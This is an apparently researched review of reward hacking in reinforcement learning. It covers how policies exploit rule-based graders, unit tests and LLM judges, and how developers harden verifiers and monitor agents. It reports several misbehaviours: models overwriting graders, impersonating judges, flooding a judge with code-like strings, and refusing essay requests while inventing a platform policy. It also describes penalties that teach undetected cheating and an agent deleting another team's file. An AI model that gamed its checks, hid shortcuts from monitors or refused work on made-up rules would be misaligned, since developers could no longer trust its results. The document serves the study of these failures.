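Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies supports this picture and compares different graders' mistakes. On MATH-500 problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

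| Grader | Typical error | Where the same error can recur | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rule | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form | Any task with answers in that form | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final score |
| Unit tests written by people | Accept wrong programs | Mostly within one task | Inflated reward, with little measured harm in small models |
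| Unit tests written by a model | Reject right programs | Mostly within one task | Less to learn from on that task |
| LLM judge, with or without special training | Accepts wrong work | Often across many tasks | A plateau or collapse if the policy finds the flaw |

Each row has exceptions. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests answer-matching rules on answers that are certain to be correct, so every rejection is an error, and finds that a rule's error rate can depend on its configuration. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers.

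Hand-written graders can also have a flaw that lets an agent earn full marks on every task, such as allowing it to overwrite the grading program. In another study in the survey, a small model learned to overwrite its grader in 99.9% of its attempts, and its true success rate ended at 1.2%.

If two graders have similar error rates, the one that mostly rejects correct work is usually safer than the one that mostly accepts wrong work. But if a hand-written rule rejects nearly every correct answer of some kind, a learned judge may be worth the risk. When both graders accept wrong work, whether an agent can use the same trick on many tasks matters more than how often the graders err on a fixed sample. Unit tests with scattered gaps are therefore a safer reward than a judge that may accept wrong work because it contains a stock phrase, even if the judge is more accurate.

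*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) finds that a verifier's mistakes on attempts at the same task tend to occur together, although differences in task difficulty may partly explain this. The paper argues that adding verifiers to a majority vote does not address this clustering.

Developers also can't rely on the training reward to reveal which kind of error their verifier makes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrong attempts that the verifier accepts. Finding them requires extra feedback, such as an audit of a sample of attempts.

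These comparisons come mostly from short problems and a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the graders used for agents, but no studies of how those graders' errors affect training. An agent that takes a hundred actions has more opportunities to find a flaw in its grader than a model writing one short program, so the 15% result is not a safe guide to how much grader error agent training can tolerate.

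## How do agents come to exploit a learned judge?

A learned judge has flaws before training begins, but a policy takes time to exploit them. The policy's work often improves for a while and then gets worse, even as the judge's scores keep rising. The first careful measurements of this pattern date from 2022, when most learned judges were scalar reward models, and later studies still use their set-up.

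### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies against a small reward model, the proxy, and used the large model's score as the gold score. The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell, an effect they called over-optimisation.

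They tracked how far each policy had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over responses. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, and the policy simply picks the response that the proxy likes best out of several, the gold score follows this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting level of 0 when d is 5. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d, although the policy had to move further before its gold score rose or fell.

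Larger reward models and more labels improved gold scores. The policy's size mattered little, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores after moving almost the same distance from the starting model. A penalty for moving away from that model worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

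Random noise in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above the mean then has an expected quality 1 point above the mean, and one that scores 4 points above has an expected quality 2 points above. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but choosing higher-scoring responses still improves quality on average. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must depart from this pattern, for example by being larger on the unusual responses that optimisation favours.

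Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. The gain in gold score grows roughly in proportion to:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from, and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. By this formula, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. The formula fitted well in experiments with three sizes of proxy, but those experiments selected or reweighted a model's responses rather than using reinforcement learning.

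### Which flaw the policy finds

These curves describe how much a policy exploits its judge, not which of the judge's flaws it will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that training can reinforce a flawed pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of rewarded attempts the pattern's exposure:

exposure = attempts per step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

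Suppose the policy makes 256 attempts per training step. One flaw appears in 1% of attempts, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so about 2.3 attempts with that flaw are rewarded per step. Another appears in 3% of attempts, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so about 4.6 are rewarded. The policy should exploit the second flaw first, although the first would look more serious in a test of the judge alone.

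To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using seven different judges. They looked for 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone symbol, a false claim of authority or a fake system message. The untrained policy wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step.

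The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning. Examples of each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning data, and together they replaced about a quarter. The researchers rotated these percentages between runs, so a pattern that was common in one run was rare in another, regardless of how readily the judge accepted it. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it, and recorded the exposure as their prediction.

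There were 36 main runs, including three without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. That first pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in two.

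No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off. The winning patterns each earned between 234 and 804 rewards before taking off, and the time to takeoff was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. In the invented example, the 60% flaw would therefore take off in about half the time the 90% flaw would need on its own.

Testing the judge alone still gives a fair indication of which flaws are dangerous. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, the judge's acceptance rate alone separated exploited patterns from the rest with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. However, the acceptance rate is a poor predictor of which flaw the policy will exploit first.

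Exposure also helps explain why a policy hacked Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier but not the less accurate original model. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the original did so on 13%. Averages over many varied probes can hide such a difference, because a policy repeats the particular strings it happens to produce. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier three times out of three and the original once.

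#### Why it happened only on hard problems

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred in runs on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. None occurred in the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight. Much of this difference arises because GRPO gives an accepted attempt a larger advantage when fewer attempts are accepted. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all attempts at the hard problems and nearly two thirds at the easy ones, so an accepted attempt had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

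A pattern also spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other attempts. A flaw that passes 60% of the time can spread on a hard problem, where the average pass rate is much lower, but training makes it rarer on an easy problem where 65% of attempts pass.

Hard problems also leave more room for false rewards. If a policy is right 90% of the time, a judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 10 points. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own verdicts about grade-school mathematics. When the answer format prevented the model from reasoning, it got only about 21% of problems right. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems,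 and after training its verdicts overstated its accuracy by only about 9 points.

#### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure at the start of training predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. As that flaw spreads, the average reward in each group approaches the rate at which the judge accepts it, and then only a flaw with a higher acceptance rate can spread. In the example, the 60% flaw spreads first. Once it dominates most groups, the 90% flaw can replace it if the policy still sometimes produces it.

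Lyu and colleagues saw this in a smaller set of six runs, each with only two planted patterns. Exposure predicted the first exploit in all six. In four runs, the policy first exploited the pattern that the judge accepted less often. In three of those, it had switched to the other pattern by step 300. In the fourth, it had stopped producing the other pattern.

Blocking one flaw may only delay exploitation. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often did not change which pattern the policy exploited first. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another pattern.

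The experiments used one small policy, runs of 300 steps and a list of known patterns. The planted patterns were far more common than normal, and the three runs without them showed no exploitation. A larger policy or a longer run might discover flaws that nobody has listed, and nobody can calculate an exposure for those in advance.

### A better judge, or a judge further ahead?

Mistakes in fluent answers are harder to list than answers that consist of a single bracket. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) gives an example from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in training. The problem asked for the total number of pictures drawn by three people. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the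 answer 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

Wang wanted to know what determines how fast and how far a policy learns to exploit such mistakes. It might be the judge's quality or how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. The distinction matters in practice because when a developer keeps the same judge while the policy improves, the judge's lead over the policy shrinks even though its quality stays the same.

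The experiment paired two small Qwen policies with judges of various sizes, in 12 combinations. Each judge received a problem and a solution, but no reference answer, and output yes or no without reasoning. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
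|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |

The judges accepted a growing share of the policies' answers, but average accuracy never rose by more than four points for any combination of policy and judge, and it fell sharply under the weaker judges. Training the larger policy on correct answers instead raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges seem to be why it failed to improve. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points from correct answers, which is within the noise, so its failure to improve may have had more to do with the policy or the training recipe.

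Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less deeply. Across families, size alone is a poor guide, as the three largest judges in the table show. A judge's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones before training was a better predictor. Its correlation with how deeply the judge was fooled was −0.69 (95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14).

To separate the effect of a judge's quality from the effect of its lead over the policy, Wang compared two judge-policy pairs chosen in advance. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. If a bigger lead protects a judge from exploitation, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have resisted it for at least as long. Instead, its false positive rate rose halfway from its starting level to 100% in about 26 steps, compared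 with about 90 steps for the 7-billion-parameter judge, which was the better of the two.

That comparison suggests that the judge's quality matters more than its lead, as does a second pair. But with 12 combinations, Wang could not statistically separate the effects of quality and lead on how fast or how far policies exploited a judge. Only one judge was smaller than its policy. It solved problems about as well as the policy did and came from a different model family, so it was a poor test of what happens when the policy is stronger than the judge.

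Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied that situation with much more capable models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their policy was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems started slightly below the judge's 67% and soon passed it. It peaked at 72.6%, then declined while the policy's reward kept rising, as Gao and colleagues had also found. With training on checked answers, accuracy reached 77.3%.

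By 30% through training, the policy was adding commentary that impersonated the judge, or a critic, to about 90% of its solutions. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words, the policy learned to exploit it sooner. However, the restriction both made the judge worse and increased the policy's lead, so the result fits both explanations Wang was trying to separate.

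### Policies that fool reasoning judges

If better judges are harder to fool, letting a judge reason before its verdict should help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without reasoning on general requests, such as essays and advice, which have no answer key. As in the 2022 study, a larger model served as the gold judge, in this case OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned from its 0-to-9 scores and then supplied the rewards for training three policies.

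Every judge without reasoning failed in the familiar way, with policies earning near-maximum scores from the judge that trained them while their gold scores rose and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges also earned steadily higher scores from the gold judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when the researchers read the outputs of the most successful policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had almost stopped answering. Asked for an essay on which habits to change to become successful, it refused, claimed that a platform policy prohibited such essays, and invented the text of that policy. It then marked the response as finished and added an assessment praising its own refusal. It used this strategy in all of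 the about 100 outputs they inspected.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares a system's answers with those of a baseline. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult prompts. The policies based on the two Qwen models were less successful. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, used a similar strategy and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts.

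Liu and colleagues also rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to describe the trick, but the judge still gave the outputs high scores.

#### What a high gold score means

Comparing the training judge's score with a gold score reveals hacking only where the two judges make different mistakes. A simple way to write this is:

training score = quality + shared error + training judge's own error

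gold score = quality + shared error + gold judge's own error

Suppose an answer deserves 2 out of 9. If only the training judge overrates it by 6 points, the training score is 8 and the gold score is 2, so the problem is obvious. If both judges overrate it by 6, both scores are 8, as they would be for a good answer. A low gold score alongside a high training score is therefore strong evidence of hacking, but a high gold score could mean either that the policy does good work or that it exploits an error both judges share.

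The reasoning judges in this experiment were especially likely to share the gold judge's errors, because they had learned by imitating its written reasoning. When the researchers skipped that stage and trained the judges by reinforcement learning alone, the policies' gold scores fell in the usual way. Yet skipping it lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge only from 85.9 to 85.1, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A judge without reasoning that used rubrics written by the gold judge reached 89.7, and policies still hacked it. Agreement on ordinary responses was a very poor predictor of what would happen in training.

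GPT-4.1 had not taught any of the judges, so shared training can't be the whole explanation. Zhou found more evidence that different models share errors. After the Qwen policy was trained on its own verdicts, its wrong answers also fooled Llama and Gemma judges more often than before. Even when one judge from each of the three families had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed in the run that Zhou reports as the most conservative. But the errors aren't always shared. Wang found that a Llama judge was hardly more likely to accept wrong answers that had fooled the smallest of the main Qwen judges than to accept other wrong answers.

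In mathematics, researchers can tell real improvement from a shared error by checking the answer, but for an essay someone has to read the output, which is how the invented policies were found.

### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

Most of these policies wrote a single response, but *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in an agent that uses tools. Gaia2 is a benchmark of everyday tasks in a simulated smartphone, with apps such as email, messaging and shopping. Its verifier compares the agent's actions that change something, such as sending an email or booking a cab, with a reference list written by people. Code checks the details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. A language model judges the parts that can vary, such as the wording of the reply.

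The researchers used an early version of this verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning. On search tasks, where the agent looks something up and reports the answer, it learned to fill its final message with strings that resembled increasingly complex code. These strings overwhelmed the judge, which accepted wrong answers. The hacking stopped after the researchers added a second judgment, the same for every task, of the message's style.

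Search tasks were probably where agents could exploit the judge most easily. Success on them depends on a single free-text action, so one mistaken verdict from the judge can earn the full reward. On a task that requires several exact bookings, fooling the judge about the wording of one message would not be enough.

The combined verifier is otherwise very accurate, with a precision of 99% on 450 attempts that people had labelled, compared with 53% for a language model judging the whole attempt.

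### Holes in code and errors in a model

When an agent exploits a hand-written grader, someone can usually identify the fault. For example, the agent could read the expected answers, the project's history still contained the official fix, or the test checked only two kinds of bad password. The same trick works every time, so a developer can reproduce it, change a permission or add a test, and confirm that the trick no longer works. There may be many such faults, as the 305 fixes in *Avalon-M1* showed, but developers can find and fix each one.

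When a learned judge accepts a wrong sum such as 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, its verdict comes from billions of parameters rather than from any one line of code. Whatever led it to accept that sum probably leads it to accept many other answers that are wrong in similar ways. Developers can train it to reject one such answer without knowing how many of the others it still accepts.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, looked for structure in these errors. They tested eight scalar reward models on 1,203 pairs of responses, each pairing a good response with one that used one of 13 kinds of trick. Every model had weak spots, but these differed between models. When the trick was to remove necessary caveats, one model preferred the good response 21% of the time and another 77%. The tricks corresponded to several distinct directions in the models' internal representations, not to one simple cue such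 as length. The researchers did not train policies against these models, so their results show where the errors are but not which ones a policy would find.

The contrast with code has exceptions. Some flaws in judges are as narrow as a software bug. One 35-billion-parameter judge tested by Lyu and colleagues accepted a lone bracket on 85% of problems but almost no other worthless answer, and a one-line rule could reject the bracket. The style check in Gaia2 also worked. Unit tests can also have diffuse errors, since an unlimited number of wrong programs may pass a weak test.

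Exploitation of a learned judge can also be harder to spot in training records than exploitation of a hand-written grader. An agent that edits a test file or downloads the official fix leaves a command in its trajectory that a monitor can search for, but a policy that has learned to write convincing wrong answers may leave nothing unusual. Wang found that the wrong answers that fooled the smallest judge were almost the same average length as other answers from the same policy (186 and 183 tokens).

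## Can a verifier be kept ahead of the agent it grades?

Developers usually choose a verifier before training starts, when the policy that might exploit it doesn't exist yet. In June 2026 the Qwen Team argued in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves, and that developers must therefore keep rebuilding the verifier alongside the agent. The team calls this co-evolution.

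### The case against a fixed reward

A fixed verifier can stop working in two ways. The policy may learn to exploit it, or the policy may pass so often that the verdicts no longer separate good attempts from better ones. When every attempt passes, GRPO has no learning signal, even if the policy hasn't exploited the verifier.

The Qwen Team wants a verifier to be scalable (cheap enough to grade training runs), faithful (close to what the user really wants) and robust (hard to fool, even for a policy that trains against it). It argues that each common grader falls short on one of these:

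| Grader | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Covers only a thin layer of what the user wants | Relatively |
| LLM judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger policy can exploit it |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are generous. The team's own web-page judges, for example, failed to agree with people on most single comparisons.

The paper calls reward hacking an inevitable result of optimising for long enough against an imperfect goal. It also cites Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem supports the claim less than it seems to, because a verifier can reject whatever it can't check. Dafny, for example, accepts only programs whose proofs succeed. Writing the right specification is usually the harder problem, and Rice's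 theorem has no bearing on it.

Several of the paper's results show that a better verifier helps, which is a more modest claim than the thesis. For example, training on feedback extracted from users' conversations with coding agents raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points. Zhang's experiments provide some evidence against the thesis, because the share of undeserved rewards did not grow when small models were trained on leaky unit tests that never changed. But those runs were short, and the thesis is about policies that keep getting stronger. A direct test would train two copies of a policy for a long time, one against a fixed verifier and the other against one that developers kept repairing. Each study of an individual defence covers only part of that comparison.

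### Testing the grader before training

Fuzzing is an old way of testing software: feed a program large numbers of strange inputs and see where it misbehaves. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to verifiers, in roughly these steps:

1. Write tasks with known answers.
2. Generate altered attempts whose correctness is known in advance, such as a solution that mentions the right number and then gives a different final answer.
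3. Grade each attempt with the verifier under test and with a stricter one.
4. Look at the attempts that the first verifier accepts and the stricter one rejects, and add the missing check.
5. Repeat with new alterations.

Ray tried this on verifiers with deliberate faults. One of them graded tool calls, the structured messages an agent uses to operate software. At first it checked only that the required fields were present, and it accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Checking the tool's name cut this to 374, and then checking the values in the fields cut it to 187. Rejecting extra fields, duplicate fields and text around the call brought it to zero.

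Ray considers the check on values the most useful fix. However, the fuzzer seems to have produced eight kinds of mistake in equal numbers, about 62 of each, and this check caught three of those kinds. A real policy would make some kinds of mistake more often than others, so a different fix could be the most useful in training.

A false positive rate of zero can also be misleading. None of the 500 calls was correct, so a checker that rejected everything would have done just as well. In another of Ray's tests, an existing tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. The mathematics tests did include correct answers, and both the open-source checker math-verify and a stricter checker accepted all 40. Math-verify also accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, while the stricter checker accepted none.

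To simulate training, Ray had a simple program choose among answer templates based on the reward each earned. With the faulty mathematics verifier, the average reward reached 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of the answers. A separate search found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials.

These simulations used no language model, and the pool of templates contained exploits from the start. A real policy may rarely write these exploits, as Lyu and colleagues found. Fuzzing measures how readily a verifier accepts a flaw, but exposure also depends on how often the policy produces that flaw, which changes during training.

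### Automated attack and repair

A fuzzer tries only the kinds of mistake its author thought of. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, have a language model look for exploits instead. They first audited 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks by asking three frontier models to cheat, without showing them the graders' code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), often in several ways on the same task.

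Their repair method starts by separating the grader from the agent. A program runs the reference solution, notes which files it changes, and from then on copies only those files into a clean container for grading. The attack and repair then go in a loop:

1. A "hacker" model reads the grader's code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task.
2. A judge model confirms that a successful attempt really was a cheat.
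3. A "fixer" model changes the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files to copy.
4. A reviewer rejects the change if it weakens the checks or alters what the task requires. Known honest solutions must still pass, and a model that has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader must still be able to solve the task.
5. The hacker attacks the repaired version.

In one task, for example, the first list of files was so broad that an agent could replace the real tests with its own. The fixer narrowed the list to the one file the agent was supposed to edit.

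The hope is that today's models can prepare graders for stronger ones. For 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, the hacker and fixer were both GPT-5.6 Luna, and the final attacks came from stronger models. The table shows how often attempts by one of these, Claude Opus 5, succeeded:

| Type of attempt | Original grader | After separation | After the repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
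| Cheating, with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating, with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone stopped most of the published exploits, but it hardly affected an attacker who could read the grader. Even after the full loop, the three stronger models succeeded in 40% to 63% of attempts when they had the grader's code. A policy in training normally can't read its grader, but it gets far more attempts than these attackers did and can learn something from every reward about what the grader accepts. The success rate without hints may therefore underestimate how often a policy would exploit the grader during training.

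Repeated attacks improved the grader more than one large repair did. When the fixer made a single repair based on up to 15 exploits, Opus 5 with access to the grader's code still fooled the grader in 83.3% of attempts. Skipping the checks on that repair lowered the rate to 72.5%, but the grader then accepted only 83.0% of honest work. A fixer can always make a grader harder to fool by making it reject more work, so testing it on honest solutions matters as much as attacking it.

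Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks across the study's three benchmarks without hints. After hardening, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. Those tasks may still be exploitable, because an exploit that works one time in five has about a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, and a policy would attempt the same task many more times than that.

### Freezing the reward between repairs

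Constantly repairing the verifier makes the agent's progress harder to judge, because a higher score may reflect better work or just an easier test. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the reward only between rounds of work.

One system builds rewards for open-ended office tasks, such as compiling a weekly report. Several models draft a list of requirements for the report, and another model turns each requirement into a check that returns a verdict and the evidence for it. If the report gives a completion rate of 92% but the check calculates 78% from the source data, the check fails the report and returns both numbers.

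The system then tests its own checks by generating outputs that should pass, outputs with a planted error, and near misses. Language models that haven't seen the checks label each one. When a check disagrees with a label, the system drafts a repair and accepts it only if it fixes at least one failure and breaks none of the cases the checks already got right. Agreement with the labels can therefore only grow during this stage. But Feng and colleagues did not measure how accurate the labels are, and they acknowledge that the rule preserves agreement with wrong labels as well as right ones.

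The system used the frozen checks to revise an agent's work and help choose among versions. On a benchmark of 50 office tasks, the share the agent passed in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0%, and on a second benchmark it rose from 78.4% to 83.7%. The system makes many more model calls than a single attempt, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the checks without a comparison at equal compute. Feng and colleagues did not use the reward for reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how long a frozen reward would stay reliable if a policy were trained on it.

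A verifier can be frozen and still co-evolve with the agent, as long as it is later updated. GRPO compares attempts only within a group, so the verifier has to stay fixed only while it grades that group. This is why *Rubric Dropout* could change the criteria at every training step. To compare scores from different weeks, a developer needs to freeze the verifier for longer or use a gold label that stays the same.

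How long a policy can safely train against a verifier depends on how quickly the policy finds a flaw. Based on runs by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation of a flaw that earns five rewards per step would rise sharply after about 50 to 160 steps. That estimate comes from one small model with planted flaws, but it suggests that a verifier that passed every check before training could still need attention within the first few hundred steps.

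### Watching the agent at work

Hardening a grader does not stop an agent from looking up the answer. The Qwen Team found that agents still did this in cleaned-up environments, so it added a monitor that, during training, checks the commands, file edits and network requests behind each patch.

The team reports results on three versions of SWE-bench. With both the monitor and the filter for defective tasks in place, passes obtained by shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures don't separate the monitor's effect from the filter's.

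If both figures are shares of all attempts, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%. A developer looking only at test results would have concluded that the monitored agent was worse, even though it did honest work far more often.

The measurement has a weakness, though, because the monitor that penalises shortcuts also appears to classify which passes are clean. If so, a shortcut it misses earns full reward in training and counts as a clean pass in the results. The fall to 0.56% shows only that the policy stopped doing what the monitor detects. To find out how much of the 60.53% is clean, the team would need a different detector or people to read a sample of the passing trajectories.

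### When penalties teach concealment

A penalty for detected cheating could also make undetected cheating more common. Baker and colleagues raised this concern in a 2025 paper, which the Qwen Team cites as a precedent for its monitor.

GRPO's arithmetic shows how it can happen. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the login bug. Five fail without cheating, and three copy the official fix, but the monitor detects only two of the copies. Without a monitor, all three copied fixes pass, and each has an advantage of +1.29. If the monitor cuts the reward for the two detected copies to 0, the undetected one becomes the only success in the group, and its advantage rises to +2.65. Discarding the two detected attempts instead raises it to +2.24. In both cases, adding the monitor reinforces the undetected copying more strongly.

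An honest attempt that also passed would have shared the benefit, so the danger is greatest on hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely succeed.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this called GRAFT. Before training, the developers add an extra set of parameters, called an adapter, to the policy. When the monitor flags an attempt, the attempt keeps its reward, but the resulting update can change only the adapter. After training, the developers remove the adapter, which removes much of what the model learned from the flagged attempts.

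Because the monitor doesn't affect the reward, the policy gains nothing by hiding from it. In the example, the undetected copy returns to an advantage of +1.29, so it can still change the ordinary parameters. Still, Hu and colleagues found that removing the adapter can also prevent hacks that the monitor could not detect. A plausible explanation is that different ways of cheating rely on similar internal features. Once the adapter supplies those features, training would be less likely to develop them in the ordinary parameters.

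The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), tested GRAFT on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, in environments where penalties taught the models to hack undetected. A similar effect appeared when a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a frontier model's trajectories that contained hacks, but through imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues say their evidence is limited to small models and simple monitors. In a large agent, honest and dishonest work may share so many skills that removing the adapter would also remove useful ones.

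### Agents that aim for the reward

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, which is about what a model does, from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it. A reward-seeking model might notice that it could write code that passes the tests without doing the task, decide that a grader would probably catch this, and do the task properly. This model isn't reward hacking, but it behaves well only as long as it believes the verifier would catch it cheating.

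*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure this motive. The researchers trained models on invented documents about two ways of writing the same Python code. In these documents, graders reward one style, a list comprehension, while either the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation calls for the other, a for-loop. A program can't use both styles for the same job, so the model's choice shows which preference it gives more weight.

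The design depends on the conflict between the two preferences. If the documents mentioned only the graders, the model might use more list comprehensions simply because it had just read so much about them.

The researchers repeated the procedure on copies of a model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning to see whether the graders' preferences gained influence as training progressed. They found that capability training increased reward-seeking.

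*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This doesn't refute the original result, because the replication was a project for a training course and Olmo's training may have differed from OpenAI's in ways that affect the result. But it is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always produces reward-seekers.

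### Do the newest models cheat less?

In early December 2026, several news outlets reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheat, including TechRadar in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website where the safety company Gray Swan publishes its tests of AI models. One of its benchmarks tests 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat.

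GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The headline of a Taiwanese report, *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026), describes a sharp drop in cheating to below 5%, but the benchmark compares different companies' models with one another, which doesn't show a drop over time.

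Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than fooling a grader. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file another team was still using.

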